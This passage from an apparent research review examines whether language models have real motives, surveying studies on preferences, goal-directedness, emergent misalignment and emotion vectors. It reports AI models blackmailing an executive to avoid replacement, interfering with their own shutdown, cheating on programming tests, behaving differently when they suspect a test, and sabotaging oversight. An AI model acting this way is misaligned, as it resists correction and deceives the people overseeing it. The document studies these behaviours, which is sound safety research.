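| Urging the model to try its hardest | 76.8% | 88.1% |
| Calling it "world-class" | 61.2% | 66.1% |
| Promising an outcome it preferred | 51.2% | 52.5% |
| Promising a harmful outcome | 40.5% | 40.7% |

With preferred outcomes, 31 of the 59 features shifted in the direction the judges favored, about as many as expected by chance. With the exhortation, 52 did. The models could therefore improve, and the judges could detect it, but outcomes the models had chosen over others did not produce that improvement. Letting the models reason before writing their essays made no difference.

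The finding applies to tasks on which a model does less than its best by default. The researchers first tried standard tests of science, mathematics and programming, where similar urging did not raise scores.

### Whether the models believed the offer

Readers of the online summary questioned how realistic the experiment was. One thought the models could probably tell that the scenario was fake, so they had no reason to write better to save pandas. The researcher who answered doubted this for two reasons. Harmful outcomes, presented in exactly the same kind of prompt, did change the writing. And when the models reasoned in writing, they rarely expressed suspicion and much more often took the offer at face value, according to two other language models that read the reasoning.

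The second reason is stronger. Post-training teaches models to avoid helping with biological weapons, so a model might write worse whenever a prompt mentions them, whether or not it believes the sponsor is real. The prompts also included an instruction to focus solely on the essay topic, which an obedient model could take to mean that it should ignore the sponsor.

Another reader suggested a more natural setting, in which a student asks for help with a class and mentions that passing it would lead to a career saving giant pandas. The researcher agreed that realism matters but said it is hard to add without hinting at what the experimenters want, and models act on such hints. A third reader asked how people would behave in the same experiment. The researcher thought human data would be useful but said it was beyond the project's budget.

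Without a human comparison, nobody knows how strong a desire has to be before this test detects it. Many people would rather save a panda than a cockroach, but would not write a better essay about bicycle lanes because a sponsor had promised to save a panda. The experiment is still good evidence that consistent choices between outcomes do not amount to a drive. The summary also suggests that people should assume these models have no desires until someone shows otherwise. That goes further than the evidence, because Zhou and Ackerman tested only one kind of preference and did not include the most advanced models of the time.

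### Liking a task and wanting its result

Nahum and colleagues reached what sounds like the opposite conclusion. They studied five older models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, using 1,305 tasks. When a model rated its motivation for the same task twice, the ratings were close. Models tended to give high ratings to explaining computer code and low ones to counting from one to a billion.

The ratings also correlated with behaviour. When a model had to pick one of two tasks, the one it consistently picked had an average rating 12 points higher than the other. When a model carried out a task, another language model graded the result. The correlation between rating and grade was between 0.33 and 0.41, where 1 would be perfect. Squaring these figures, the ratings account for roughly 11 to 17 per cent of the variation in grades, which Nahum and colleagues say is comparable to what psychologists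 find in people.

Both studies can be right because they changed different things. Nahum and colleagues compared different tasks, while Zhou and Ackerman kept the task the same and changed only the consequences of doing it well. A model could work better on code than on counting, and its work on code could still stay the same whatever a sponsor offers for it.

When a reader of the online summary brought up the earlier study, the researcher made this point and added that a rating of a task may be partly a prediction of how well the model will do it. The ratings give this some support. When Nahum and colleagues asked the models to break down their motivation, the answers fell into two groups, which the researchers call "want" (interest, challenge and value) and "able" (mastery and lack of fear). Both correlated with overall motivation. A model that represents counting to a billion as impossible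 could rate the task low, avoid it and do it badly because of what it can do rather than what it wants.

The models' answers about volunteering at an animal shelter are an even clearer sign that the ratings are not simply reports of a model's own motives. The models said they were highly motivated to do it, although a chatbot cannot do physical work such as walking a dog. A group of 162 people judged how motivated a typical person or a typical AI system would be by various tasks. They expected a person to be highly motivated to volunteer at a shelter and an AI to be unmotivated. The models seem to have answered from what they had learned about people. If so, they were representing a motive, possibly while playing someone who has it.

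Nahum and colleagues also ran a version closer to the sponsorship experiment, in which they promised the model $1,000 for completing the task. This raised the model's reported motivation and made it more likely to choose the task, but the effect on the quality of the work varied between models. In all but one model, the threat of losing money had a stronger effect than the promise of gaining it. Telling the models that the task was probably too difficult and that there was "no point in trying hard" reliably made their work worse.

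That line is close to an instruction to try less, just as Zhou and Ackerman's exhortation is an instruction to try more. Together, the experiments suggest that models respond strongly to what people write about effort, and much less reliably to what people offer in return for it. One would expect this of a system that developers have trained to follow instructions, though it would be odd in an employee who wanted the money.

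Preferences may still affect what a model recommends. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model can't strategically pursue a harmful goal, for example by underperforming on purpose, unless its preferences influence its behaviour. The researchers tested whether they do when nobody tells the model to act on them. According to Zhou and Ackerman's summary, the models' preferences predicted their donation advice and their refusals, but had mixed effects or none on how well they did tasks. If chatbots leave a charity out of their advice to millions of users, it could lose a lot of money, even if no model works harder or takes a risk for a rival charity.

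*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* reports a direction in a model's activations that can predict which of two tasks the model will choose. This makes it less plausible that the choices are arbitrary words that reflect nothing inside the model, but it doesn't show that the model would try harder at the task it prefers.

### Preferences that change with the wording

An adopted motive should also guide a system across situations. *What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), a US Federal Reserve working paper, tests this with a game from experimental economics. Player A offers Player B a share of a pot of money. If Player B refuses, Player A keeps the whole pot, so a player in A's position who wanted only money would offer nothing.

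Most of the ten models made offers close to half. The size of the pot hardly mattered, which suggests a stable rule. To describe the rule, Cook and colleagues used a formula in which a player values money but dislikes having more than the other person. For offers of up to half the pot, a simplified version is

value = (1 − p) − α(1 − 2p),

where α measures the dislike of being ahead. Their estimate for Phi 4, a Microsoft model, is an α of about 1.48. Keeping everything is then worth 1 − 1.48 = −0.48, and an even split is worth 0.50. The corresponding estimate for people, from a review of earlier experiments, is about 0.42, which makes keeping everything worth 0.58. By this measure, Phi 4 cares more about equality than people do.

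The preference was much less stable when the researchers changed the model's role. Llama 4 Scout, a Meta model, advised Player A to offer about 1 per cent of the pot, but offered about 46 per cent when it was a player itself. Cook and colleagues then kept the payoffs but rewrote the game as a currency-trading problem, in which a trader decides how large a discount to offer a buyer. The models' answers moved towards zero, and both Llama 4 models they tested offered nothing.

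A person might do the same without being inconsistent. Someone who shares a windfall with a stranger out of fairness might still refuse, as a trader, to give away half of a client's money, because that would be doing the job badly. People in experiments also tend to be less generous when the other player is more distant or anonymous, as Cook and colleagues mention. So the change does not prove that the models had no preference for fairness.

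The models' explanations raise more doubt. Phi 4 justified offering 40 per cent partly on the grounds that such offers are "commonly accepted". That would be a good reason in the better-known version of the game, where a refusal leaves both players with nothing, but here a refusal would have given Phi 4 the whole pot. The model was apparently repeating what economists have written about the better-known version. Cook and colleagues think the currency version works partly because it makes models less likely to draw on that literature.

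Behaviour was less orderly on a harder problem. The researchers told the models to act as an unemployed worker who receives job offers, and to maximise their lifetime income. Nearly all the models sometimes accepted a permanent wage lower than the unemployment benefit they would lose. That choice makes no sense for someone who wants income, however patient or impatient they are. The models may have lacked the goal, or had it and made mistakes.

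*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compares models' answers to standard preference tests with their choices in strategic games. The models seemed to care more about their partner's payoff and about the environment in the tests than in the games. Concern about inequality explained little in either setting, although Cook and colleagues had found a great deal of it. The values a model appears to have therefore depend heavily on how researchers test for them, so it is difficult to attribute a lasting drive to a model using any one method.

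### The e-mail agent that faced replacement

A weak preference for pandas is harmless, but a preference for staying in operation could lead a model to resist the people in charge of it. The best-known evidence comes from Anthropic's simulation of an e-mail agent that can blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. In 2025 Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers in versions of it. In the main comparison, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96 per cent of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent.

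The agent had a reason to act besides its own survival, because its instructions gave it the goal of promoting American industry and the company was about to change direction. Anthropic therefore tested the two pressures separately. Either the threat of replacement or the conflict over goals could be enough to produce blackmail, which almost disappeared when neither was present. The models' behaviour thus depended on whether the agent in the scenario had something to gain.

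Anthropic also asked Claude Opus 4 to consider, before acting, whether it was in a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1 per cent of the runs in which it concluded the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those in which it concluded it was being tested. These figures fit two explanations. A model with a drive to survive might behave well when it suspects it is being watched, and a model continuing a thriller would be more likely to write blackmail after writing that the danger was real.

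Anthropic reports a clean record for later Claude models, which is an improvement whatever the cause. But many people have written about the scenario, so a newer model may recognise it. To find out whether the underlying disposition is gone, researchers would need to test models in situations that look nothing like the original.

### The shutdown tests

Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, ran a much simpler experiment in 2025. Models worked through a series of basic mathematics problems on a computer. After the third problem, the models received a warning that asking for the next one would shut down the computer. They could allow the shutdown or interfere with it to keep working.

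OpenAI's o3 interfered with its shutdown in 79 of 100 runs when it had no instruction about what to do. When the prompt said that it might receive a message about a shutdown and asked it to "allow yourself to be shut down", it still interfered in 7 of 100 runs. News that an AI had disobeyed an order to switch off attracted a lot of attention.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied that the instructions were ambiguous, because the model had been told to finish a set of problems and could not both do that and accept the shutdown. When they rewrote the prompt to make clear that allowing the shutdown took priority, even if some problems remained unsolved, the interference stopped completely in the models they tested.

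This is strong evidence about those models. If o3 had been protecting its own existence, clarifying which of two instructions took priority should not have removed the behaviour, unless its wish to keep running was too weak to outweigh a clear instruction. The simpler explanation is that the model treated the shutdown as an obstacle to its task, a habit that training on long tasks could produce.

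Ambiguity does not explain every result, however. Palisade later tested more models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and varied the instructions. Some models still interfered despite an explicit instruction not to, and the highest rate of interference in any test was 97 per cent. The rate depended on how clearly and strongly the prompt gave the instruction, and on how much the wording suggested that the model's survival was at stake. Surprisingly, the models were less likely to comply when the instruction was in the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions.

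A model that ignores a clear order to stop is a safety problem whatever the cause. But if a model cared only about staying on, there would be no obvious reason for its behaviour to depend on where an instruction appeared in the input. The fact that it does suggests that at least part of the behaviour comes from how models weigh competing instructions.

### Survival, persistence or a story

The shutdown tests offer some support for Hinton's argument about survival as a subgoal, since o3 kept the computer running and continued working on its problems. But such a subgoal is not a lasting drive to stay in operation. Boudry and Mitchell think that models which seem to fight for their lives are only playing a part.

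All three explanations can account for an agent that resists being switched off, but they make different predictions about what happens when someone changes the test:

| Change to the test | Staying on helps with the task | A lasting drive to stay on | Continuing a story |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task is already finished | Resistance stops | Resistance continues | Depends on the plot |
| The replacement will pursue the same goal at least as well | Resistance stops | Resistance continues | Depends on the plot |
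| The setting is dull, with no secrets or drama | Resistance continues | Resistance continues | Resistance becomes rare |
| Staying on means doing the task badly | Resistance stops | Resistance continues if the drive is strong enough | Depends on the plot |

Anthropic made the second change in a test described in its safety report on Claude Opus 4. E-mails in the test said that the replacement shared the model's values and was more capable, yet Claude Opus 4 still resorted to blackmail in 84 per cent of runs. An agent that wanted to survive only to achieve its goals should have welcomed such a successor, unless it doubted the e-mails. The result therefore counts against Hinton's explanation in this case. It is consistent with a lasting drive to survive, but also with the model acting out a story about an AI that refuses to die.

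Palisade's experiment comes close to the third change. Its mathematics problems contained no affair, villain or deadline, yet o3 interfered with the shutdown in most runs when it had no instruction to allow it. Boudry's explanation is weaker here, because it would have to treat the model's behaviour as continuing a story about a diligent worker, and a theory that can call any behaviour a story predicts nothing. A desire to finish the task explains the interference better, and also explains why a clearer instruction ended it.

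The two experiments therefore seem to have found different things. The blackmail looks more like playing a role, because the researchers supplied so much of the plot. The interference in Palisade's test looks more like persistence at a task, because the model had to stay on to finish the problems. Neither is good evidence of a lasting drive to survive, because neither shows a model staying on at the expense of something else it pursues.

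The first and fourth changes would be more informative. If a model interfered with a shutdown after it had solved the last problem, neither its task nor a misunderstanding about priorities could explain the interference. If it also accepted lower scores to stay on in ordinary work, the story explanation would be hard to defend. And if models reliably accepted shutdown in such tests, even when they had no reason to suspect a test, it would be fair to conclude that the pleas they write in fiction don't reflect a motive to avoid shutdown.

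Hinton's argument could still hold for future systems, since a model may fail to protect itself simply because it doesn't plan far enough ahead.

### Separating goals from ability

In all these experiments, a model that fails to pursue something may not have the goal, or may not be able to achieve it. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) deals with this by measuring how fully a model uses the abilities it has. The researchers test a model on the parts of a task separately to estimate how well it could do on the whole, then compare that estimate with how well it does. To take a simplified example, suppose a model's results on the parts suggest that it could score 80 on the whole task. If it scores 60, it has left a quarter of its ability unused. A weaker model that could score only 50, and does, is more goal-directed despite its lower score.

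Behaviour can still mislead if a model is wrong about its surroundings. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined both behaviour and internal activity. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, navigate text mazes one step at a time. It did worse in mazes that were larger or had more walls, but rotating or mirroring a maze, or swapping its start and goal, made no significant difference. This is what one would expect from a system trying to reach the goal, not just repeating a familiar pattern of moves.

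Some mazes contained a key. When the model needed the key to open a door on the way to the goal, it fetched it and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door, which made the key useless, the model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its mistaken moves took it closer to the key. In mazes with two equally short routes, it took the one with the key about two-thirds of the time.

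Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned in training to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association competed with the task they had set. If so, the model picked up a slight tendency to go for keys from text about games, and this affected its actions even though nobody had asked it to collect keys. This is a modest example of what the second claim predicts. The tendency was much weaker than a drive, since the model usually left the useless key alone, and the researchers have not traced it to particular training text.

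To find out what the model represented, the researchers trained probes to reconstruct the maze from its internal activity. The reconstructed maps usually put the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions but were often wrong about walls. The researchers then worked out the best moves on each map. Of the model's moves that were mistakes in the real maze, about 58 per cent would have been correct on the reconstructed map. The model could therefore have made those mistakes while pursuing the goal, because its representation of the maze was inaccurate.

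That percentage probably overstates how well the maps explain the model's mistakes. The model had only four possible moves, so some mistakes would match the best move on a blurry map by chance. The maps also predicted the model's moves less well than the real maze did, until the researchers allowed for several possible positions of the model and the goal. When they altered the internal activity to move the goal, the model's choices changed only if they altered all the layers at once. They regard a causal link between the representations and the behaviour as not yet established.

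A similar method could help with the shutdown tests. Researchers could look for one state that represents the coming shutdown as something to avoid and another that represents the next problem as something to finish. To learn which one leads a model to interfere with the shutdown, they would have to change one without changing the other and see whether the interference stops.

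## What happens when the training text or the internal representations are changed

Some researchers have changed the text a model learns from, or what that text implies about the Assistant, to see whether the model's behaviour changes. Others have steered the model's internal activity while it runs. These experiments are the most direct tests of link (c), because they can show when knowledge of a motive starts to affect what a model does.

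### Acting on a description

An early experiment tested whether a model would behave in a certain way after training on text that only describes the behavior. In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the largest version of GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, which means they trained it further on a fairly small set of examples. The examples were descriptions of seven invented chatbots. One description said that a chatbot called Pangolin answers in German, but the training text gave no examples of Pangolin doing so. They then put an English question to "Pangolin" and checked the language of the reply.

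Repeating a single wording of each description 300 times had almost no effect. The model behaved as described at most 6 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent before fine-tuning, and the researchers attribute the difference to noise. With 300 paraphrases of each description, the figure rose to 17 per cent. When the question named only the company that made Pangolin, so that a model had to combine two facts, the best score was 9 per cent. Even small models could recall the descriptions, but they were much worse at acting on them.

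Berglund and colleagues then added reinforcement learning. They trained a smaller model, LLaMA-7B, to write film reviews as Pangolin. A positive review earned up to 1 point and a review in German earned 10 more, although the prompt did not mention German. They had already trained the model on text about Pangolin, and after 500 updates it wrote in German 88 per cent of the time. A comparison model that was not trained on that text never learned to earn the bonus. Afterwards, the first model also tended to answer in German when the prompt named other chatbots.

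The description led the model to try speaking German, the reward strengthened that behaviour, and it then spread to characters that were not in the description. A motive could become a default in the same way, though speaking German is not itself a motive.

### Adding text about AI to pre-training

Pre-training is the stage in which a base model learns to predict text. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether what a model reads about AI at this stage affects how it behaves as an AI. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters each on about 550 billion tokens, changing only the material about AI. One model read ordinary web text. Another read text with most discussion of AI filtered out, which removed about 9 per cent of the documents. Others read ordinary text plus synthetic documents, such as news articles, research papers and film summaries,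 in which AIs behaved either well or badly in high-stakes situations. The synthetic documents made up about 1 per cent of the total.

The researchers tested the models on 4,174 scenarios, each with two possible actions, one of them harmful. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor can make it faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own values. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the scenarios, but not the other 1,503. The table shows how often the models chose the harmful action. The last column shows the results after the researchers put the models through the same post-training and told them to be helpful, honest and harmless.

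| Text about AI | Base model, scenarios the documents covered | Base model, other scenarios | After post-training, scenarios the documents covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 44.7% | 39.6% | 33.5% |
| Most of it filtered out | 30.9% | 21.7% | 27.7% |
| Badly behaved AI added throughout | 50.8% | 40.1% | 20.9% |
| Badly behaved AI added at the end | 73.5% | 67.9% | 42.6% |
| Well-behaved AI added throughout | 9.2% | 5.9% | 9.3% |
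| Well-behaved AI added at the end | 0.9% | 0.6% | 9.4% |

The effect of filtering is evidence against premise 3. Nobody included ordinary discussion of AI in the training data to make models choose harmful actions, but the model trained on it chose them 14 percentage points more often than the filtered model. This supports Anthropic's explanation that stories about evil AI contributed to the self-preserving behaviour in its tests, although Tice and colleagues studied much smaller models. Filtering may also have left the model with little information about how an AI would behave, but that alone would move its choices towards 50 per cent, and they moved further from it.

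The good examples had a large effect that mostly survived post-training. When the researchers spread the bad examples throughout training, the finished model chose harmful actions less often than the model trained only on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour might make it easier for post-training to correct. When they added the bad examples only at the end, using about a tenth as much synthetic text, the finished model chose harmful actions more often than the ordinary one. So the effect of a text depends on when it appears in training as well as how much of it there is.

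These results show a change in how a model predicts an AI will behave, which is roughly how the researchers describe their test. The models chose between two written options and gave up nothing by choosing either. The added text also barely changed their scores on questionnaires about personality traits such as agreeableness. Tice and colleagues trained each model only once, and their post-training did not include the reinforcement learning on long tasks that developers now use. It is unknown whether the effect would survive such training.

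### Which character the text is about

A story can describe a motive without implying that the Assistant has it. Most of the documents that Tice and colleagues added did imply this, because they described how AIs behave and the test asked the model to act as an AI. Tice and colleagues also tried two collections of fiction that were less closely connected to the Assistant.

The researchers made one collection, of about 880 million tokens, by rewriting out-of-copyright books to include a kind and dependable AI, such as a companion for Huckleberry Finn. The other contained 28,872 stories about a virtuous being whose name was a special symbol. Neither collection improved the model's choices nearly as much as the documents about AIs in high-stakes situations. But when the researchers told the model trained on the stories that it was the being in them, it chose harmful actions less often than the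 model trained on ordinary web text.

This suggests that a story character's motive influences a model more when something identifies the model with that character. The comparison is imperfect, because in the fiction experiments the researchers had also filtered discussion of AI out of the rest of the text, which reduces harmful choices by itself. Much of the fiction was also plot and scenery, and its situations were less like the test.

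### Insecure code and what it implies

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues ran a better test, which kept the bad behaviour in the training examples and changed only what it implied about the Assistant. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python programs, paired with answers that contained security flaws. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) recounts that the model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) adds that it advocated enslaving humans. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on a narrow task leads to harmful behaviour in unrelated areas.

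*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect did not appear when Betley and colleagues trained on secure code, or on insecure code with an educational purpose. So exposure to insecure code alone was not enough to produce it. The difference seems to be what the answer implies about whoever wrote it. A programmer who slips a security flaw into a stranger's program is careless or hostile, while one who writes a flawed program for a class on security is being helpful.

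If training selects a character, the effect of each example is easy to calculate. Suppose a hostile character starts with a weight of 1 per cent and gives insecure code to an unsuspecting user 80 per cent of the time. The helpful character has a weight of 99 per cent and does so 2 per cent of the time. One example of such code multiplies the odds on the hostile character by 80/2 = 40, from 1:99 to 40:99, which raises its weight to about 29 per cent. A second example raises it to about 94 per cent. If the user has asked for insecure code, though, both characters might supply it 90 per cent of the time. The odds are then multiplied by 90/90 = 1, so the weights do not change. Real training changes a model far more gradually, but the same comparison applies.

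Researchers have turned this into a technique called inoculation prompting. During training, they add an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour, so that producing it no longer implies a bad character. They leave the instruction out when people use the model. Tice and colleagues describe the technique as one of the best current defences against emergent misalignment. They also tried to prevent the problem by adding examples of AI behaving well to pre-training, but this did not work.

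Wang and colleagues found the same effect with bad advice about health, law, cars and several other subjects. When they asked a version of GPT-4o trained on incorrect car-maintenance advice how to make money quickly, its suggestions included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. The effect also appeared when they used reinforcement learning to reward a reasoning model, o3-mini, for wrong answers. A score carries much less information than a written answer, so they think the training drew on a representation the model already had. In its written reasoning, the model sometimes referred to characters such as a "bad boy persona".

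The loss of safety training can't be the whole reason that models trained on bad examples become broadly misaligned. Wang and colleagues trained versions of the models that had never learned to refuse harmful requests on such examples, and these became broadly misaligned too.

The new behaviour met part of the standard for an adopted motive, because it appeared across many subjects and no prompt told the model to play a villain. But the main test was 44 questions, and the model lost nothing by answering them with hostile remarks. A model can also behave badly without making such remarks. A model that Wang and colleagues trained to cheat on real programming problems showed no misalignment on the 44 questions, but in other tests it was more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight.

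### The toxic persona

Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to find out what had changed inside GPT-4o. This is a second network that learns to describe a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a very large set. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the activity, and researchers try to work out its meaning from the texts that activate it most.

Out of 2.1 million features, the researchers picked 1,000 whose activity had risen most after the bad fine-tuning. They then steered the model with each one:

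new activity = old activity + *α* × *d*,

where *d* is the feature's direction and *α* is the strength of the steering. A positive *α* adds the feature and a negative one suppresses it. Ten features had an especially strong influence on misalignment, and the researchers named the most powerful one the "toxic persona". The pre-training texts that activated it most were mainly quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o answer like a comic-book villain, and suppressing it made the misaligned models behave much better.

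This is good evidence that a character learned from human writing can drive what the Assistant says. It also explains how a narrow lesson could affect behavior more broadly, since strengthening a character who gives bad advice also strengthens that character's other traits.

The misalignment was easy to reverse. Fine-tuning the misaligned GPT-4o on about 120 examples of secure code left only 0.1 per cent of its answers misaligned, and a similar amount of correct health advice left 0.5 per cent. In another experiment, the internal representation of the toxic persona became more active when only 5 per cent of the training examples were bad, even though the test questions revealed no misalignment at that level.

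Researchers can also find directions for character traits without a sparse autoencoder. In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues developed "persona vectors" to monitor and control such traits. According to Vetter and colleagues, such research has found that training on different subjects produces similar directions for misalignment.

Vetter and colleagues tested persona features in four open models from Meta, Alibaba and Google. After fine-tuning on bad data, the models gave misaligned answers 17 to 35 per cent of the time. Steering a single feature in Gemma 3 27B raised the rate to 62 per cent without making too many answers incoherent. Steering randomly chosen features that had also shifted during fine-tuning almost never had this effect. Suppressing harmful features often reduced misalignment, and so did adding good ones. In a Llama model fine-tuned on bad medical data, adding a feature linked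 to claims of being an assistant cut misaligned answers from 23 to under 2 per cent.

The most effective Gemma 3 feature made the model call itself a "harmful assistant" and propose cruel plans. The model sometimes added that its suggestions were hypothetical, which would make more sense if it were playing a villain than if it wanted to carry out the plans.

### Reading about villains is not enough

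If the harmful features come from stories about villains, training a model on more of those stories might make it act like a villain. Vetter and colleagues searched one million web documents for those that most strongly activated the features. Many were about fictional villains, domination or manipulation, and others were sarcastic opinion pieces. The search shows what kind of text activates the features but not where each model learned them, because it used a public collection rather than the models' actual training data, which the developers have not published.

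The researchers fine-tuned each model on the 1,000 documents that most strongly activated one of its features representing a motive. The feature became more active in 21 of 23 cases, but the models did not reliably turn hostile. Some of their answers began to resemble web pages instead.

Vetter and colleagues then cleaned up a selection of the documents and paired each with a suitable question, so that the text appeared as the assistant's answer. At most 4.6 per cent of the resulting model's answers were misaligned, and at that rate 32 per cent were incoherent. Next, they had GPT-4o mini write new questions and answers inspired by the same documents. Training Gemma 3 on 1,000 of these made 10.4 per cent of its answers misaligned, with fewer than 10 per cent incoherent. When random documents were used as inspiration instead, 4.0 per cent of answers were misaligned.

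Both the subject matter and the way the text was written therefore contributed to the effect. One interpretation Vetter and colleagues offer is that the synthetic answers attach an existing character to the role of assistant, which would explain why they work better than stories containing the same ideas. But the human-written texts were also presented as the assistant's words, so presenting villainous text this way was not enough by itself. The difference could come from the form of a direct answer or from something about text written by a language model. The researchers leave this open.

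Wang and colleagues similarly found that ordinary human-written data produced broad misalignment only when the model also became slightly incoherent or had been slightly misaligned to begin with. These results are evidence against the simplest version of the second claim, that a model acquires a motive by reading enough about it.

### Building emotion vectors from stories

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic looked for more ordinary human states in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They began with 171 words for emotions, including "happy", "calm" and "desperate". For each word, they had Claude write 12 short stories on each of 100 topics, about 205,000 stories in all.

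They fed the stories back into the model and recorded its internal activity from the 50th token of each story onwards, by which point the emotion should be clear. To get the vector for "desperate", they averaged the activity over all the stories about desperation and subtracted the average across all the emotions. They also removed patterns common in emotionally neutral text. This left a direction in the model's activity associated specifically with desperation.

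The vectors responded to more than emotional words. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary of the research, describes a test in which a user said they had taken some Tylenol and the researchers changed only the dose. As the dose rose to a dangerous level, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector became less active.

To test whether the vectors affected preferences, Sofroniew and colleagues had the model choose between pairs of activities from a list of 64. They converted its choices into Elo scores, the ratings used to rank chess players from their wins and losses. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2465, putting data into tables scored 1374, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector tended to score high, and those that activated the "hostile"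 vector tended to score low.

The researchers then steered the model while it read half of the activities and left the other half alone. Steering with "blissful" raised the scores of the steered activities by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, the chance of choosing an activity that is *D* points ahead of another is

*P* = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400)).

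If the model were equally likely to choose either of two activities, adding 212 points to one would raise the chance of the model choosing it to about 77 per cent, while subtracting 303 points instead would lower that chance to about 15 per cent.

So a concept that Claude had expressed in stories about other people strongly affected what it chose as the Assistant. But the researchers added the vector at the words describing the activity, so they may have changed how pleasant the activity seemed rather than what the model wanted. The model was also only stating preferences, and earlier experiments found that stated preferences are a poor guide to how hard a model works.

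### Desperation, blackmail and cheating

To study actions, the researchers also put an early, unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the role of the e-mail agent that faces replacement and can blackmail an executive. The "desperate" vector became active when the model read the executive's pleading e-mails about his affair. It became active again when the model, with seven minutes left, considered its position and decided on blackmail. It returned to normal when the model went back to routine e-mails.

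Without steering, this version blackmailed the executive in 22 per cent of runs. Goldenberg and Gross (2026) report in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* that steering the model toward "desperate" and away from "calm" raised the rate to 72 per cent, while steering in the opposite direction reduced it to zero. Anthropic says the released version rarely resorts to blackmail.

Some other emotions had less predictable effects. Moderate "anger" increased blackmail, but at high levels the model told the whole company about the affair and lost its leverage. Reducing "nervous" also increased blackmail, as if the model had become less hesitant.

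The same vectors affected whether the model cheated on programming tasks. Anthropic gave it tasks that it could not complete honestly, such as adding up a list of numbers within an impossibly short time. The "desperate" vector became more active with each failed attempt, peaked when the model considered cheating, and became less active when a trick that exploited the tests succeeded. Steering with "desperate" made the model cheat more often, and steering with "calm" made it cheat less often.

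Suppressing "calm" led to outbursts in capital letters as well as more cheating. Adding "desperate" increased cheating just as much, but the model's written reasoning sometimes stayed composed and methodical. A monitor that read only the text could therefore miss the state influencing the model. The composed reasoning also makes it less likely that the model cheated just because it was continuing an emotional scene it had written.

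### A motive or a changed prediction

Anthropic calls these states "functional emotions", meaning that they influence the model much as emotions influence people, but it doesn't claim that the model feels anything. The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross think this goes too far. They argue that human fear narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body to act, and that these changes last for a while. They think the study shows that Claude represents emotion concepts and that these affect its output as any other part of the context does, but they see no evidence that its motivational state shifts.

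They also point out that the same emotion produces varied patterns of brain activity in people, so a single consistent vector for fear looks more like a learned concept than an emotion. This objection is weaker than it seems, because the researchers made each vector by averaging across 1,200 stories, which produces one vector per emotion however much the individual cases vary.

The study itself supports their point about lasting changes. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the vectors are mostly local, meaning they follow whatever emotion is relevant to the words the model is reading or about to write. If Claude writes a story about a grieving widow, the vectors follow her grief and may return to the Assistant's situation when the story ends. The researchers found no continuous activity that amounted to an emotional state of the Assistant's own. However, the network can use its activity from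 earlier parts of the text, so it could keep track of such a state without keeping it active.

A system can have a drive without having a lasting mood. Someone can be afraid of snakes for years but feel fear only when a snake appears. Claude could likewise have a disposition to become desperate in certain situations, stored in its parameters and inactive the rest of the time. In an example Anthropic gives from ordinary work, the "desperate" vector became active during a long coding session when Claude detected that it was using up its token budget, although nobody had prompted it to play a desperate character.

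Another reason desperation is a poor candidate for a drive is that it has no goal of its own. The desperation vector made the model more likely to commit blackmail when it faced replacement and to cheat when it faced an impossible test. The goal came from the situation each time, and the vector affected how far the model would go to reach it. This makes desperation a part of motivation in the functional sense, but not a wish to survive.

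Prediction could also explain the steering results. The vector became active for the executive's desperation as well as the agent's, so the model seems to use one representation for both, much as people do according to simulation theory. Adding the vector could make the network continue the text as though the current character were desperate. The network would then write blackmail because desperate characters in fiction often do terrible things.

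These explanations overlap for an agent, because the software carries out whatever the network predicts the Assistant will do. They still imply different behaviour in ordinary jobs without steering, where only a motive should keep pushing the model's choices towards the same outcome. The coding session is weak evidence that the representation can become active in ordinary work, but it isn't evidence that the representation serves a constant aim.

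Post-training also affects which emotions the Assistant tends towards. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 inherited its emotion vectors from pre-training, and that post-training made "broody", "gloomy" and "reflective" more active and "enthusiastic" less active. Post-training therefore changed how the model uses concepts it had learned from human writing.

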